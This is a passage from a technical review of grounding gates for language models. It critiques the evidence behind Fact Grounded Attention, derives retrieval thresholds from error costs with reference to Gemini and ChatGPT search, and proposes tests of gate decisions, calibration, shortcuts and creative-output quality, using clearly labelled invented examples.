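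This is consistent with the conditions Gupta attaches to the accuracy guarantee: the gate must reach the threshold, the recogniser must link the right product, the database must contain the fact, and the allowed tokens must cover every valid way of writing the answer. Gupta says that if these conditions fail, the system relies only on the change to attention. It can do that when the gate is low, but it cannot detect that it has linked the wrong product, and the vocabulary limit would then force it to give that product's figure.

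The always-open result is the best evidence that the gate is useful. Keeping the gate open lowered accuracy by 28 points, even though every question in the test needs a fact from the database. If the gate made one decision per question, keeping it open should have done no harm. Accuracy probably fell because the gate normally acts token by token, opening for the figure and closing for the ordinary words around it. Gupta reasonably interprets the result as evidence that the gate "prevents over-grounding", but this over-grounding happened within factual answers.

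The hand-set gate makes this explanation less certain. Its value is 0.8 for questions, and every prompt in the test is a question, so it may have been open throughout. Yet that version scored 87.1%, compared with 71.4% for the always-open one. The difference may be because "always open" means a value of 1, or because the hand-set gate drops to 0.2 once the model starts writing its answer, but Gupta doesn't specify either.

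The learned gate can't be credited with all of the 12.6-point difference between the hand-set and trained versions, although Gupta attributes the difference to it. Training also replaced a random projection matrix with a learned one. Separating the two effects would require a version with the trained projection and the hand-set gate, which Gupta doesn't report.

### How the facts reach the answer

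FGA's equations use fact vectors to compute attention scores, but the values that attention combines still come from the tokens in the text. In the iPhone question, extra attention to "iPhone 15 Pro" therefore gives the model more of the information it already has about that phone. If the model never stored the capacity of 3,274 mAh, the extra attention will not supply it. The vocabulary limit can supply it, because it permits only tokens that agree with the database.

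Accuracy was still 79.2% without the vocabulary limit, so changing attention alone raised the score by about 73 points. We would have expected the limit to account for most of the accuracy. The model may have stored most of the facts and failed to use them, though that seems unlikely for so many detailed specifications. The implementation may instead do more than the equations describe.

The hand-set version's 87.1% is equally puzzling. A random projection produces negative affinities about as often as positive ones, so it should draw attention away from the product's name as often as towards it. The vocabulary limit scored only 61.8% on its own in the ablation, so it does not seem to explain the result either. The trained gate may have triggered the limit less often than the hand-set one, but Gupta does not report how often either did.

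One test shows that the database controls the output. Gupta changed the iPhone's recorded battery capacity from 3,274 to 3,500 mAh, and the answer changed in under a second, without retraining. This is an advantage over storing facts in the weights, but the test doesn't show whether the new figure reached the answer through attention or through the vocabulary limit.

In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) tested a similar change to attention with better controls. They modified flan-t5-small, a model with only 77 million weights, by adding a learned amount to the attention scores between tokens whose concepts were linked in a knowledge graph. On 200 questions that require combining facts, the model gave 2.76 times as much attention to concepts relevant to the answer as to irrelevant ones, but the ratio was the same with the mechanism switched off. The learned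 addition changed none of the answers. It averaged 0.002, whereas the ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 4.3.

Making the addition larger did not help. At 1,000 times its learned strength, the addition averaged about 2 and changed 122 of the 200 answers. F1 fell from 0.188 to 0.157. At 10,000 times, F1 fell to 0.111, and only this drop was statistically significant. Duggal and colleagues also tried a version closer to FGA, in which a sigmoid scaled the addition according to each concept's relevance to the question. After training, the addition reduced attention to every concept by a small, almost uniform amount. F1 rose slightly, to 0.197, but it rose by the same amount when they shuffled the relevance scores.

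This experiment is not a replication of FGA. Its model is much smaller, its additions to attention scores come from links in a graph instead of fact vectors, and it has no vocabulary limit. But it shows that adding to attention scores can have no effect at low strength and a harmful effect at high strength, which makes Gupta's 73-point gain from attention alone more surprising.

Other designs avoid the puzzle by taking values as well as keys from the outside source. In *TokenMem* (2026), for example, the model processes a retrieved passage separately, a second attention step attends to it, and a learned gate controls how much of the result enters the main calculation. Information from the passage can therefore reach the output directly.

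### The evidence for staying shut

The training pairs and the accuracy test consist entirely of questions with factual answers. A gate that opened for every question would therefore make the right decision for each prompt as a whole on the specification test. The context features make this shortcut easy to learn because they encode whether the text looks like a question and how many known entities it names. "Could you write a love poem to my iPhone 15 Pro?" looks like a question and names a known entity, so it might well open the gate, while "State the battery capacity of the iPhone 15 Pro" might leave it shut.

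Gupta's direct evidence about creative text is one plot and one number. The plot shows gate values for factual and non-factual contexts, and Gupta reports a clear separation between "factual" and "creative" contexts. But in describing the plot, Gupta does not name the creative texts or say how many there were or who labelled them. If they were poems with no product names, the gate could have separated them from the factual texts by counting entities.

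The gate's expected calibration error is 0.042. When contexts are grouped by gate score, each group's average score differs from the share of its contexts that needed grounding by about 4 percentage points on average. This is good calibration, but a gate can be well calibrated without separating factual from creative text. The figure also depends on the same undescribed contexts.

Gupta also does not score any creative output or compare stories written with and without FGA, so the claim that the gate preserves the model's creative abilities rests only on the gate's values. Gupta warns in the paper's ethics discussion that relying too much on factual grounding "could diminish creative capabilities".

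Adding creative examples to the training data would not have been difficult. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, trained a classifier to decide whether a prompt needs fact-checking. Its 50,000 training examples came from 14 datasets, with questions as examples that need checking and story prompts, code and opinion requests as examples that don't. The classifier was right on 96.4% of validation examples, but it could have used differences in style between the datasets, as the classifiers of Cheng and colleagues could. It also switches on a fact-checker rather than grounding.

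### A poem under the vocabulary limit

If the FGA gate opened during creative writing, the damage would depend on whether it reached the 0.80 threshold. Suppose a model is writing a poem about the iPhone 15 Pro and is about to complete the line "You are my pocket" with "lantern". With the gate at 0.79 and a grounding score of 5, the product's name gets about 52 times its usual relative weight. This may make the poem more about phones, but "lantern" remains possible. At 0.80 the factor rises only to 55, but the vocabulary limit now applies. "Lantern" then has zero probability unless it is consistent with the phone's specifications, and the line might end with "3274" or "USB-C" instead.

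A builder could reduce this damage by allowing ordinary words as well as figures from the database. The model could then write its poem, but it could also write something other than the correct figure in a factual answer, so the guarantee would be weaker. Gupta does not say how large the allowed set is or whether it changes during a sentence, and most of the harm from a false opening depends on those choices.

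Many creative requests would escape both effects even with the gate fully open, because they mention nothing in the database. If a poem about peonies mentions no phone, laptop or car in the database, the recogniser finds no entity, G is zero and there are no retrieved facts to limit the vocabulary, so a sensible implementation would leave the poem alone. FGA may therefore be fairly safe for most creative writing when its database covers a narrow subject. A database as broad as Wikipedia includes characters and places that appear in many stories, so protecting creative writing would depend far more on the gate.

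At best, the evidence supports the claim that FGA reliably repeats facts about recognised products and that its gate improves factual answers by limiting where grounding applies. The gate may also stay low for the creative texts in the plot, but it is unknown whether it would stay low for a story about a product in the database.

### Versions and code

Gupta posted the paper on 27 September 2025 and revised it on 2 October. No third version had appeared by January 2026. The abstract on the listing page makes a stronger claim than the one in the paper, describing a model that "cannot hallucinate when facts exist in its knowledge base" without mentioning the conditions for the guarantee.

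The paper links to its code and full set of questions, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. Running the code could show how the facts reach the answer and how often the gate triggers the vocabulary limit. The questions can't test the claim about creative text, because Gupta describes all 1,107 as queries about product specifications.

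## Setting the threshold

FGA limits the model's vocabulary once its gate reaches 0.8. This threshold is chosen separately from training the gate. The same retrieval gate might trigger a search for nearly every prompt with a threshold of 0.1 and for hardly any with 0.9. The best value depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose a gate gives a prompt a score *p*, and the scores are calibrated, so about 36% of prompts scored 0.36 need grounding. C_false is the cost of a false opening and C_missed the cost of a missed one, each compared with making the right decision. If the gate opens, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it stays shut, the expected cost is *p* × C_missed. Opening is therefore cheaper when

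(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_missed

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

open when *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Only the ratio of the costs matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

If the gate in a medical assistant opens unnecessarily, the answer might take a few seconds longer and add a small fee. If it stays closed when external knowledge is needed, the answer might contain an outdated dose. In a story-writing tool, an unnecessary opening might fill a scene with encyclopaedia prose, while a missed one might leave a wrong date that the writer can correct later. The table uses invented penalties for these errors in each tool and applies them to a prompt scored 0.36.

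| | Medical assistant | Story-writing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false opening | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of a missed opening | 19 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1/20 = 0.05 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Expected cost of opening at 0.36 | 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 |
| Expected cost of staying shut at 0.36 | 0.36 × 19 = 6.84 | 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 |

A medical assistant should search and a story tool should not, even though the gate gives the prompt the same score in both. FGA's threshold of 0.8 implies that wrongly opening the gate is four times as bad as wrongly keeping it closed. That ratio seems sensible for a system where wrongly opening the gate could insert a product detail, such as a battery capacity, into a poem.

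### Gemini's dynamic retrieval

Google gave developers a threshold of this kind in 2024. In June, *Google Cloud expands grounding capabilities on Vertex AI* (Gokturk, 2024) announced *dynamic retrieval*, which would let Gemini models search the web for some prompts and answer others from stored knowledge. The aim was to avoid paying for searches that added nothing. In October, *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024) announced the feature for the Gemini API, which connects developers' programs to the models.

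The system gave each prompt a score from 0 to 1 and searched if the score was at or above the threshold. Google set the default threshold at 0.3 and published scores for five example prompts. The Google Cloud guide *Grounding with Google Search* listed the same scores but a default of 0.7.

| Prompt | Score | Google's comment | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a poem about peonies" | 0.13 | Needs no grounding | Shut | Shut |
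| "Suggest a toy for a 2yo child" | 0.36 | Needs no grounding | Open | Shut |
| "Can you give a recipe for an asian-inspired guacamole?" | 0.55 | Search can help but isn't strictly required | Open | Shut |
| "What's Agent Builder? How is grounding billed in Agent Builder?" | 0.72 | Requires search | Open | Open |
| "Who won the latest F1 grand prix?" | 0.97 | Requires search | Open | Open |

At the default threshold of 0.3, the system searched for toy suggestions even though Google commented that the request needs no grounding. Any threshold above 0.36 and up to 0.72 would have matched Google's comments on the poem, the toy, Agent Builder and the grand prix.

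If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.3 implies that a missed opening is about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as a false one. On that assumption the toy search is defensible, because staying shut has an expected loss of 0.36 × 0.7/0.3 = 0.84, compared with 0.64 for opening. But the cloud default of 0.7 implies that a false opening is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed one. Google gave no reason for the difference in either guide.

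Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick gave a launch price of $35 per 1,000 grounded queries, or 3.5 cents each. If that fee were the only cost of a false opening, a threshold of 0.3 would imply that a missed opening has a net cost of about 8.2 cents. Since a missed opening also saves the fee, the missing information would be worth about 11.7 cents. That value is far too low for a medical dose and may be too high for a toy suggestion, so developers had good reason to follow the advice to test other thresholds.

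These calculations may rely too heavily on the scores. Neither Google Cloud's technical reference nor the guides report how often searching helped at a given score, although the reference's definition sounds like a probability: how likely information from Google Search is to help answer the prompt. The example scores may also not be fresh measurements. In Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG*, the question about Agent Builder is now about a product called Agent Search, but its score is still 0.72.

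### What the score measured

Google described the score as the benefit a prompt could get from up-to-date search results. At the two ends of its list, this matches the division between creative and factual text, with a poem about peonies at 0.13 and a sports result at 0.97. But Gokturk explained that the model judged whether a prompt was about facts that never change, change slowly or change fast, and gave "Tell me the capital of France" as a request that needs no search. That purely factual request therefore belongs on the same side of the threshold as the poem. A satirical poem about yesterday's election could reasonably get a high score.

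Judging by how fast facts change also misses some gaps in a model's knowledge. Kalai's birthday never changes, but DeepSeek-V3 could not supply it. If the score depended only on the speed of change, it would be low for that question, and the gate would stay shut when external knowledge was needed. The published examples include only one creative request, so they provide very little evidence of how the score treated stories and poems.

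### Choosing a threshold from real prompts

Google advised developers to collect a representative set of queries, sort them by score and pick a threshold that suited their use. Developers could do this because the API returned the score with the answer. In one sample response, a question about the weekend weather in Chicago scored 0.969.

To choose a threshold after sorting the prompts, the developer needs to label which ones needed grounding, then add up the cost of the errors at each possible threshold. The table shows these totals for 1,000 invented prompts, of which 233 needed grounding, using the costs from the medical and story-writing examples. Real prompts would differ between the two tools, but using the same set for both isolates the effect of the costs.

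| Threshold | False openings | Missed openings | Medical cost | Story cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always search) | 767 | 0 | 767 | 3,068 |
| 0.2 | 375 | 8 | **527** | 1,508 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 33 | 777 | 633 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 78 | 1,527 | 258 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 138 | 2,627 | **158** |
| Never search | 0 | 233 | 4,427 | 233 |

The formula gave a threshold of 0.05 for the medical assistant, but 0.2 is best because the scores run too high. Of the 400 prompts that scored below 0.2, only 8 (2%) needed grounding, less than the 5% that would justify a search. With enough labelled prompts, a builder can therefore choose a good threshold even if the scores are not calibrated. The formula does not need such a sample, but the builder must already have checked the scores for calibration.

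The gate is only modestly useful for the medical assistant, where the error penalty is 527 with the gate and 767 when always searching. For the story tool, a badly chosen threshold is worse than never searching. At a threshold of 0.6, the penalty is 258, compared with 233 for never searching.

### What became of the setting

Developers using current models through the main Gemini API can no longer set this threshold. According to Google Cloud's older guide, only Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 supported dynamic retrieval, and Gemini 2.0 did not. Google ended support for Gemini 1.0 Pro on the API in February 2025 and shut down the 1.5 models in September 2025. As of August 2026, the Google Cloud guide shows a sample response from Gemini 2.0 Flash in which the field that held the score in the older sample is empty.

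As of August 2026, the documentation for Agent Search, a separate Google Cloud service, still included the dynamic retrieval setting, with a default threshold of 0.7. Its sample code used Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the documentation, the search service assigns the score, which may explain why the feature works there with a model newer than Gemini 1.5. If developers leave out the setting, the service searches for every prompt.

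Google says that newer models on the main API read the prompt, judge whether a search could improve the answer, and write one or more queries if so. Its documentation gives the example "Who won the euro 2024?", for which the model decides to search. Under Gokturk's 2024 explanation, that question might well have counted as one to answer from memory, because the result will never change.

The new process also changes the cost of a false opening. Google charges for each search query that a Gemini 3 model runs, whereas with earlier models it charged once per grounded prompt. A needless search with three queries therefore costs three times as much as one with a single query, and the developer does not know the number in advance. A developer who wants a strict cost limit can still put a separate gate in front of the model and offer the search tool only for prompts that pass it. A search then happens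 only if the gate opens and the model calls the tool, so either can cause a missed opening.

### When ChatGPT searches

OpenAI publishes a similar policy in words. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves. Administrators can turn search off for their organisations. OpenAI tells developers that a model will typically search if the prompt asks for information from after its training data ends, and that they can control this choice with a setting.

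Google's 2024 documents named prompts that should not trigger a search, such as requests for a poem or the capital of France. OpenAI's rule covers these only by implication, since neither would benefit much from current information. Its phrase "would benefit" also doesn't specify how much benefit is enough, so it is unclear whether the rule calls for a search when someone asks for a toy suggestion, which might benefit a little from information about this year's products.

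Both companies' rules are mainly about how current the information must be, so neither is a policy of grounding factual text and leaving fiction alone. Written rules also don't show how readily a model searches. In the comparison by Amani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched about six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat on the same prompts. Each model in effect has its own threshold, which users and developers can see only by counting searches.

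### Soft gates and asking the user

A single cut-off can give opposite decisions for scores of 0.29 and 0.30, even though the prompts may be nearly identical. A soft gate avoids this jump, but is better only under certain conditions. If grounding at half strength does half the good and half the harm, the expected loss changes linearly as the gate opens. It is therefore lowest at one end of the range, so either a fully open or a fully shut gate does at least as well as any setting in between.

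A soft gate does better when small errors are disproportionately cheap. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the error, a full false or missed opening costs 1, and *p* is 0.36. The best hard gate stays shut, at an expected cost of 0.36. A soft gate set to 0.36 has an expected cost of

0.64 × 0.36² + 0.36 × 0.64² = 0.23

A partly open gate could be realistic inside a network, where a weak influence may shift word choice in a story without forcing any particular fact into it. It is not realistic for web search, because a system cannot run 36% of a search.

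The other way to handle uncertain prompts is to ask the user. If the question costs C_ask in time and annoyance, and the user always answers correctly, asking is the cheapest option when

C_ask / C_missed < *p* < 1 − C_ask / C_false

For the story tool, a C_ask of 0.5 gives a band from 0.5 to 0.875. The tool would write unaided below the band, search above it, and ask within it. In the invented sample, 60 of the 100 prompts scored from 0.6 up to 0.8 needed grounding, a rate of 0.6, which puts them in the band. Leaving the gate shut for these prompts adds 60 to the total, while asking about all of them adds 50, so the total falls from 158 to 148. This is a small gain for interrupting one request in ten, and it would disappear if C_ask were 0.6.

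For the medical assistant, a C_ask of 1 leaves no band in which asking is the best choice, since a question is as bad as a needless search and the assistant may as well search. Asking is most useful when both errors are serious and a question is only a minor interruption. A manual search button, like the one in ChatGPT, doesn't interrupt the user, but it helps when the gate wrongly stays closed only if the user suspects that something is wrong.

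Whether users answer correctly also depends on the question. A writer knows whether the dates in a story should be historically accurate, but can't know whether the model has stored them, so "Should the dates be real?" is a better question than "Should I search the web?"

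## Testing whether the gate works

A threshold chosen on one sample of labelled prompts may suit that sample partly by luck, so a builder should test the gate on new prompts. The test should check the gate's decisions first, then the text that results from them.

### Scoring the decisions

As in the RAGate tests, *precision* is the share of openings that were correct, and *recall* is how often the gate opened when a prompt needed grounding. The *false-opening rate* is how often it opened when a prompt didn't need grounding.

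Precision depends on the share of prompts that need grounding. The table shows a gate that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of prompt, so its recall is always 95% and its false-opening rate is always 5%.

| Share of prompts that need grounding | Correct openings per 1,000 prompts | False openings per 1,000 prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
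| 12% | 114 | 44 | 72% |
| 3.4% | 32 | 48 | 40% |

The 12% row matches the share of turns that annotators marked as needing knowledge in RAGate's dialogues. The last row comes from a related problem, deciding when a chatbot should look up old messages. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied ten people's long-running conversations with an AI companion in *RealCompanion* and found that only 3.4% of messages in a random sample depended on anything outside the current thread.

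Test sets often have equal numbers of prompts that do and don't need grounding, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. In AR-Bench, the 2024 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, half the prompts in each test should open the gate. Their combined probes were 90.38% accurate on the factual-request test. If that accuracy were the same on both halves, precision would fall to about 70% where 20% of prompts need grounding, and to 56% where 12% do.

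The false-opening rate depends on which prompts the tester picks as not needing external knowledge, but not on this balance. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran searches on only 2 of 200 common-knowledge questions. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) used a harder test, in which every tool on offer was irrelevant to the request. Leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the rate for open-source models reached 37.5%.

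A *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-opening rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that needs grounding scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. In Google's published examples, the two prompts that required search (0.72 and 0.97) both scored higher than the two that needed no grounding (0.13 and 0.36), so the AUROC is 1, but four prompts are too few to show much. In the companion study, detectors of messages that needed the past did only slightly better than chance. Behnam and colleagues argue that most memory benchmarks can't be used to detect excessive retrieval because retrieval helps on nearly every item, so they added 434 conversation openers that needed nothing from the past.

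All these measures depend on correct labels. *Look It Up* has 783 questions about events before the models' training data ended, and treats them as answerable without search. But GPT-5 mini answered only 52.3% of them correctly without search, and 84.6% with search available. Counting every search on these questions as a false opening would penalise many useful searches. Labelling each question by whether the model answers it correctly without search would avoid this.

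Human labels have limits too. For *WildSEEK* (2026), three trained annotators sorted the same 990 queries by how open-ended they were, for instance separating questions with a single factual answer from those requiring analysis. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.62. If people disagree this much, small differences between good gates mean little. A token-level gate also needs labels finer than one per prompt. The method in *WildClaims* (2025) may work here. It extracts the factual claims from chatbot replies and then marks the ones worth checking.

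Testers should record what the system did rather than ask the model whether it would search. In their 2026 study of tool necessity, Cheng and colleagues found that models' yes-or-no statements about needing a tool differed substantially from what they did when they had to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that a model's stated need for help did not consistently predict whether it used the tool.

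### Testing calibration

A builder who sets the threshold from costs also needs calibrated scores. To find the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the tester sorts prompts into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and calculates

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of prompts in the bin) × |average score − share that needed grounding|

For example, if a bin holds half the prompts, their average score is 0.3, and 20% of those prompts needed grounding, the bin adds 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05.

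A useless gate can have a perfect ECE. Suppose 20% of prompts need grounding and the gate gives every prompt a score of 0.2. All the prompts fall in one bin, where the average score equals the share of prompts that need grounding, so the ECE is 0. But the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold opens the gate for every prompt or for none.

A gate can also separate the prompts perfectly but be poorly calibrated. A gate that gives 0.6 to every prompt that needs grounding and 0.4 to every other prompt has an ECE of 0.4, yet its AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 0.5 produces no errors. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if the prompt needed grounding, 0 if not), is 0.16 for both gates, so it isn't enough to tell which fault a gate has. It is best to report ECE and AUROC together. Gupta's calibration error of 0.042 for Fact Grounded Attention is hard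 to interpret without the AUROC.

Builders who use a model's stated confidence as the gate's score should test its calibration with the search tool connected. The four models tested in *Look It Up* became more accurate with search (GPT-5 rose from 75.5% to 90.7%), but their stated confidence became less well calibrated.

### Testing for shortcuts

A gate can do well on all these measures by detecting a surface feature that happens to accompany the right decision. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, 58% of the questions that needed a search contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "latest", compared with only 1 of the 200 other questions. Each model's score runs from −1 to 1 and is roughly the share of questions where it searched and answered correctly minus the share where it wrongly didn't search. Among the questions that needed a search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored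 0.83–0.85 on those with a time cue, but only 0.57–0.58 on the 83 without one.

Paired prompts can reveal such shortcuts. The two prompts in each pair share one feature, but the gate should open for only one of them. These examples are invented and assume that the facts are in the source but not in the model.

| What stays the same | Gate should open | Gate should stay shut |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "How much does saffron cost this week?" | "Write a limerick about the price of saffron." |
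| Playful question | "O wise toaster, who won last night's final?" | "O wise toaster, what do you dream about?" |
| Command | "Name the current mayor of Chicago." | "Name my new kitten." |
| Question about a leader | "How old is the prime minister of Norway?" | "How old should the prime minister of Veldmark, the country in my novel, be?" |
| Factual keywords | "Summarise Spain's unemployment statistics for 2026." | "Write a sonnet that uses the words 'Spain', 'unemployment' and '2026'." |

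A pair should count as correct only if the gate is right on both prompts. A gate that always opens is right on half the single prompts but on none of the pairs, and one that opens by coin toss is right on a quarter of the pairs. A gate that responds only to the topic fails every topic pair.

Researchers have already built several parts of a test for these gates. To isolate creative intent, Glazer and colleagues wrote two story prompts for each of 50 sets of three words. For "petrol, diesel, pump", one prompt was for a straightforward story and the other was for a story that was not about filling up at a petrol station. Both prompts are for fiction, so the test would have to replace the first with a factual question that uses the same words.

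*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) has 500 pairs of questions, in which one question needs a particular tool and the other doesn't. But the second question also lies outside the tool's subject, so a gate could tell the two apart by topic. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to keeping form fixed. Its 18 test environments vary the difficulty within each kind of task, so that some cases need a tool and others don't.

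The keyword test has a precedent in research on routers, which choose the model that answers each request. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) added words related to mathematics or code to prompts that the routers had sent to a weaker model, from categories such as writing and role-play. This changed 98% of the routing decisions on average. A grounding gate might be just as sensitive to a year or a product name in a request for a poem.

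Pairs that should get the *same* decision are also useful. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people each reword some of 600 factual questions, so that every question had two new versions. The rewording changed a 32-billion-weight model's decision to retrieve in up to 55% of cases. They also used a language model and software to produce versions that were informal, harder to read, misspelt, ungrammatical, or phrased as statements or commands. Misspelling did the most damage, lowering a model's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% on one set of multi-step questions.

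A builder can test whether a gate confuses fiction with obscure fact by giving it invented names. The underlying model can often tell the difference, though the gate may not use all of that ability. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured the probability that a model assigned to a thing being real. On average, this was 0.992 higher for real things than for well-known fictional ones, and 0.938 higher than for newly invented ones. Training on confident documents about a single invented thing reduced the gap between real and newly invented things to 0.620, so the test is worth repeating after any fine-tuning.

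The test should also include subjects that were absent from the gate's training data. It should report results separately for each subject, since search rates vary by subject. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT searched more often for travel prompts than for health prompts. Their study and most of the tests described here mainly cover English, so builders serving other languages would need to translate the pairs and have native speakers check that the translations keep the original purpose.

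Single-turn tests miss errors that build up during a conversation. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that unnecessary searching compounds over successive turns. A useful test would place the same poem request at the start of a chat and after several factual questions. Averages can also hide rare failures. In the companion conversations, a search limited to recent messages succeeded in 95.9% of all cases, but in only 2.2% of those where the relevant message was much older.

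All these comparisons need the same system instructions throughout. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 of 1,000 prompts instead of 634. Labels inside the prompt can matter too. Behnam and colleagues found that models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the same old messages were called "memories" instead of "earlier messages".

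### Measuring creative writing

Better gate decisions don't always produce better text, so the builder also has to score the output. On a set of school arithmetic problems, *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* reports a retrieval precision of only 27.3%, yet accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2%. The paper attributes the gain to the reflection that a search prompted, not to the retrieved text.

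Factual answers can be checked against a reference, but creative writing needs at least three measures, which are the quality of each text, its originality, and the diversity of several texts written for the same prompt. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared stories written and revised entirely by people with stories written and revised entirely by AI. Human raters found the AI stories more creative, but the AI stories were also more alike, which scoring each story separately would not reveal.

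The most direct way to measure quality is to ask people to rate texts or choose between two versions, without telling them which one was grounded. Automatic judges cost less but may miss small losses. In a task on new uses for products in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), an AI judge gave all four models a perfect 5.00 for both fluency and flexibility. A version made slightly worse by grounding could easily have received 5.00 too. The judge's originality scores were more useful, ranging from 3.40 to 4.05.

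In the study by Amani and colleagues, automatic judges agreed with people 93% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, but much less closely on overall answer quality. Literary quality is probably at least as hard to judge, so a builder should check the automatic judge against human ratings of the texts being tested.

Creative benchmarks also measure different things. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares several. In Chatbot Arena's creative category, users choose between two replies to their own prompts. Models' scores in this category correlate at 0.87 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation is 0.47 for Mazur Creative Writing, where AI judges check whether a story includes required elements and is well told. A gain in the Chatbot Arena score may therefore have little to do with creativity.

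One of the story tests used by Glazer and colleagues scores originality by how much each sentence differs in meaning from the one before, averaged over the story. The scores match expert judgements fairly well for ordinary stories, but they could be misleading for a gate. If the gate opens by mistake and puts a sentence about battery capacity in the middle of a love poem, the large jump in meaning might raise the score. Human ratings of originality are therefore safer for testing a gate.

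Diversity needs many samples of each prompt. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compare a model with people who responded to the same prompt:

diversity ratio = (1 − average similarity between model texts) / (1 − average similarity between human texts)

If pairs of model stories have an average similarity of 0.80 and pairs of human stories 0.75, the ratio is (1 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.80. A ratio of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as people's. In tests with 50 samples per prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all fell below 1 on stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects.

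Stories written without grounding can be very similar. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Adding outside facts might make such stories more varied, so a tester shouldn't assume that grounding always reduces diversity.

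A change can also improve one measure and worsen another. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trained models to mark the parts of a text where they should write more freely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance between stories rose from 0.309 to 0.458, and the score from a model of human writing preferences rose from 5.93 to 6.65 out of 10. But relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. Sahu and colleagues also compared story structure, using a language model to reduce each story to a graph of characters and events and estimate how many edits would turn one graph into another. This comparison is useful for testing a gate because changing only the names or places in a story does not make it count as new.

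### Comparing five versions of the system

The output test should compare five versions, or *arms*, on the same prompts: grounding never on, always on, on at random, controlled by the gate, and controlled by the true labels. The random arm grounds as many prompts as the gate does, as in the RAGate experiment. If the gate does no better than the random arm, its choice of prompts adds nothing, even if it uses grounding much less often than the always-on arm.

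Tests of routers show that this is a serious possibility. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) compared commercial routers with random routing, and some did worse. The researchers then built a router that avoided the main faults they had found, but they still could not distinguish its results from those of random routing.

For a hard prompt-level gate, two runs per prompt are enough, one with grounding and one without, because every other arm of the test uses one of these outputs. Running both on every prompt also shows where the gate stayed closed but grounding would have helped. Amani and colleagues could not measure this because they did not force a search when the model chose not to run one. GPT-5.3-chat's answers scored higher for factuality on prompts where it didn't search (3.97) than on prompts where it did (3.50), and they infer that models judge well when search is unnecessary.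 But the prompts without a search may have been easier, and searching might still have improved some of the answers.

The following results are invented. The test has 400 factual prompts, of which 200 need outside facts, and 600 creative prompts that need none. Grounding raises accuracy from 10% to 80% on the factual prompts that need outside facts, but lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on the other factual prompts. It also lowers all three creative scores. The gate opens for 170 of the 200 prompts that need outside facts, 40 of the other 200 factual prompts and 30 of the 600 creative prompts.

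| Arm | Prompts grounded | Factual accuracy | Quality (out of 10) | Originality (out of 10) | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | 0 | 52.5% | 7.00 | 5.00 | 0.800 |
| Always on | 1,000 | 85.0% | 6.60 | 4.50 | 0.700 |
| Random | 240 | 60.3% | 6.90 | 4.88 | 0.776 |
| Gate | 240 | 81.8% | 6.98 | 4.98 | 0.795 |
| True labels | 200 | 87.5% | 7.00 | 5.00 | 0.800 |

The gate's recall is 85%, its precision 71% and its false-opening rate 9%. It preserves nearly all the creative quality but is about 3 points less accurate than constant grounding, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much the builder values each. The 30 missed openings led to 21 fewer correct answers and the 40 false openings on factual prompts led to 2 fewer, so missed openings account for nearly all of the accuracy gap between the gate and the true labels.

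The gate beats the random arm by about 21 points, but that gap doesn't measure how well the gate detects missing facts. It opened for 210 of the 400 factual prompts, and opening it for a random 210 of them would have given an accuracy of 69.6%. So about 9 points of the gain come from identifying factual prompts, and the other 12 from choosing well among them.

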